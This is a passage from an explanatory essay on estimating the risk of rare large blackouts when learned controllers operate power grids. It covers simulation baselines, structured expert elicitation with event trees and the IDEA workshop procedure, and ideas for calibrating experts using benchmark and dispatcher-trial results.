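For western blackouts above 30,000 MW, a ratio of 0.8 would lengthen the fitted return period from 23 years to 29. The 23-year figure is very uncertain, but a utility can judge whether the controller is an improvement without it. The utility needs a ratio for blackouts of the size it cares about, because a ratio measured on smaller ones may be different.

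Pairing doesn't make rare failures more frequent, so the analyst still needs importance sampling or splitting. The sampling has to cover disturbances that are dangerous under either policy. If the analyst selects only those that are dangerous under present practice, the test will include few of the failures that the controller introduces.

The hardest part is probably modelling present practice. OPA's dispatcher is close to perfect, so comparing against it would make a learned controller look too dangerous. The "do nothing" baseline in the Grid2Op studies is much worse than any real control room and would make the controller look too safe. Real dispatchers could work through some of the same disturbances in a training simulator, but each session takes a few hours, so a utility could collect hundreds of results rather than 100,000.

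### Asking experts

Engineers also use structured expert judgement for events that they can neither count nor model well. In *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, Bell, Bedford and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was its first application to power system resilience. Experts were asked how likely a large power system is to shut down completely. The paper doesn't name the system, but its examples point to Britain's.

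The researchers doubted that anyone could estimate this probability directly, so they laid out the steps to a shutdown in an event tree. Each path starts with low frequency, low voltage, overloaded equipment or oscillations. The branches include whether the operator corrects the problem, whether a cascade follows, whether automatic load shedding stops it and whether the grid splits. Multiplying the rate of the starting event by the probabilities along a path gives the rate for that path.

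Eleven experts attended a workshop lasting a day and a half. They included network operators, protection specialists, a power station operator and an academic. The workshop followed a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate):

1. The group discussed each question, and then each expert privately gave a best estimate and a range meant to contain the true answer with 90% probability.
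2. Overnight, the researchers processed the answers.
3. The next morning, the group discussed the anonymised range of estimates for each question.
4. Each expert privately gave a second set of estimates.

The researchers also asked the experts calibration questions about past incidents on the same system, and already knew the answers. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten. The final estimates give more weight to experts who did well on these questions and whose ranges were narrow enough to be informative.

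Discussion brought the experts closer on only some questions. On one question, three of them changed their best estimates considerably. On another, the estimates remained far apart, and two experts widened their ranges after hearing the others. On a third, one expert still disagreed strongly with the rest. The resulting probability is confidential, and the paper doesn't report the calibration scores, so outsiders can't judge how accurate the experts were. The researchers also thought the workshop was too short and found that people unfamiliar with probabilities struggled with the questions.

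Disagreement at each branch adds up along a path. If four branch probabilities are each uncertain by a factor of 3, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 9 when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 81 when they all go in the same direction.

The experts can also estimate probabilities only for what the tree contains. Bell and colleagues knew of no major disturbance in which high voltage had played a part, so they didn't make it a separate starting event. They did allow for high voltage to disconnect generators and cause low frequency, which is roughly what happened in Spain in 2025. But in 2020, the experts would have had no example to base that path's probability on.

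For a learned controller, the difficulty lies mainly in one branch, whether the software would relieve a stressed grid. The workshop found that whether the operator would do so was perhaps the most important judgement, and that experience of system operation mattered most in making it. Nobody has comparable experience with a learned controller. The participants did raise a related concern, that vendors' control software is often a black box and sensitive to upgrades.

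Researchers could, in principle, calibrate experts on failures specific to AI by asking them to predict the results of a benchmark test. The questions could include how often a controller will fail on a new grid, how much faulty measurements will reduce its survival, or how its results will change after retraining. The test results would be available within days. Ten questions would be enough to expose serious overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has an 83% chance of getting seven or fewer right, compared with 7% for a well-calibrated expert.

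Better calibration questions would come from a trial in which the controller recommends actions and dispatchers decide whether to take them. Experts could predict how often dispatchers will reject its advice, or how often a rejected action would have overloaded a line in simulation. These questions would test the experts' judgement only of failures common enough to count. An expert who correctly predicts a failure rate of 1 in 20 may still be wrong by a factor of 100 about an event that occurs once in 1,000 years, and no calibration question could reveal that error in time to be useful.
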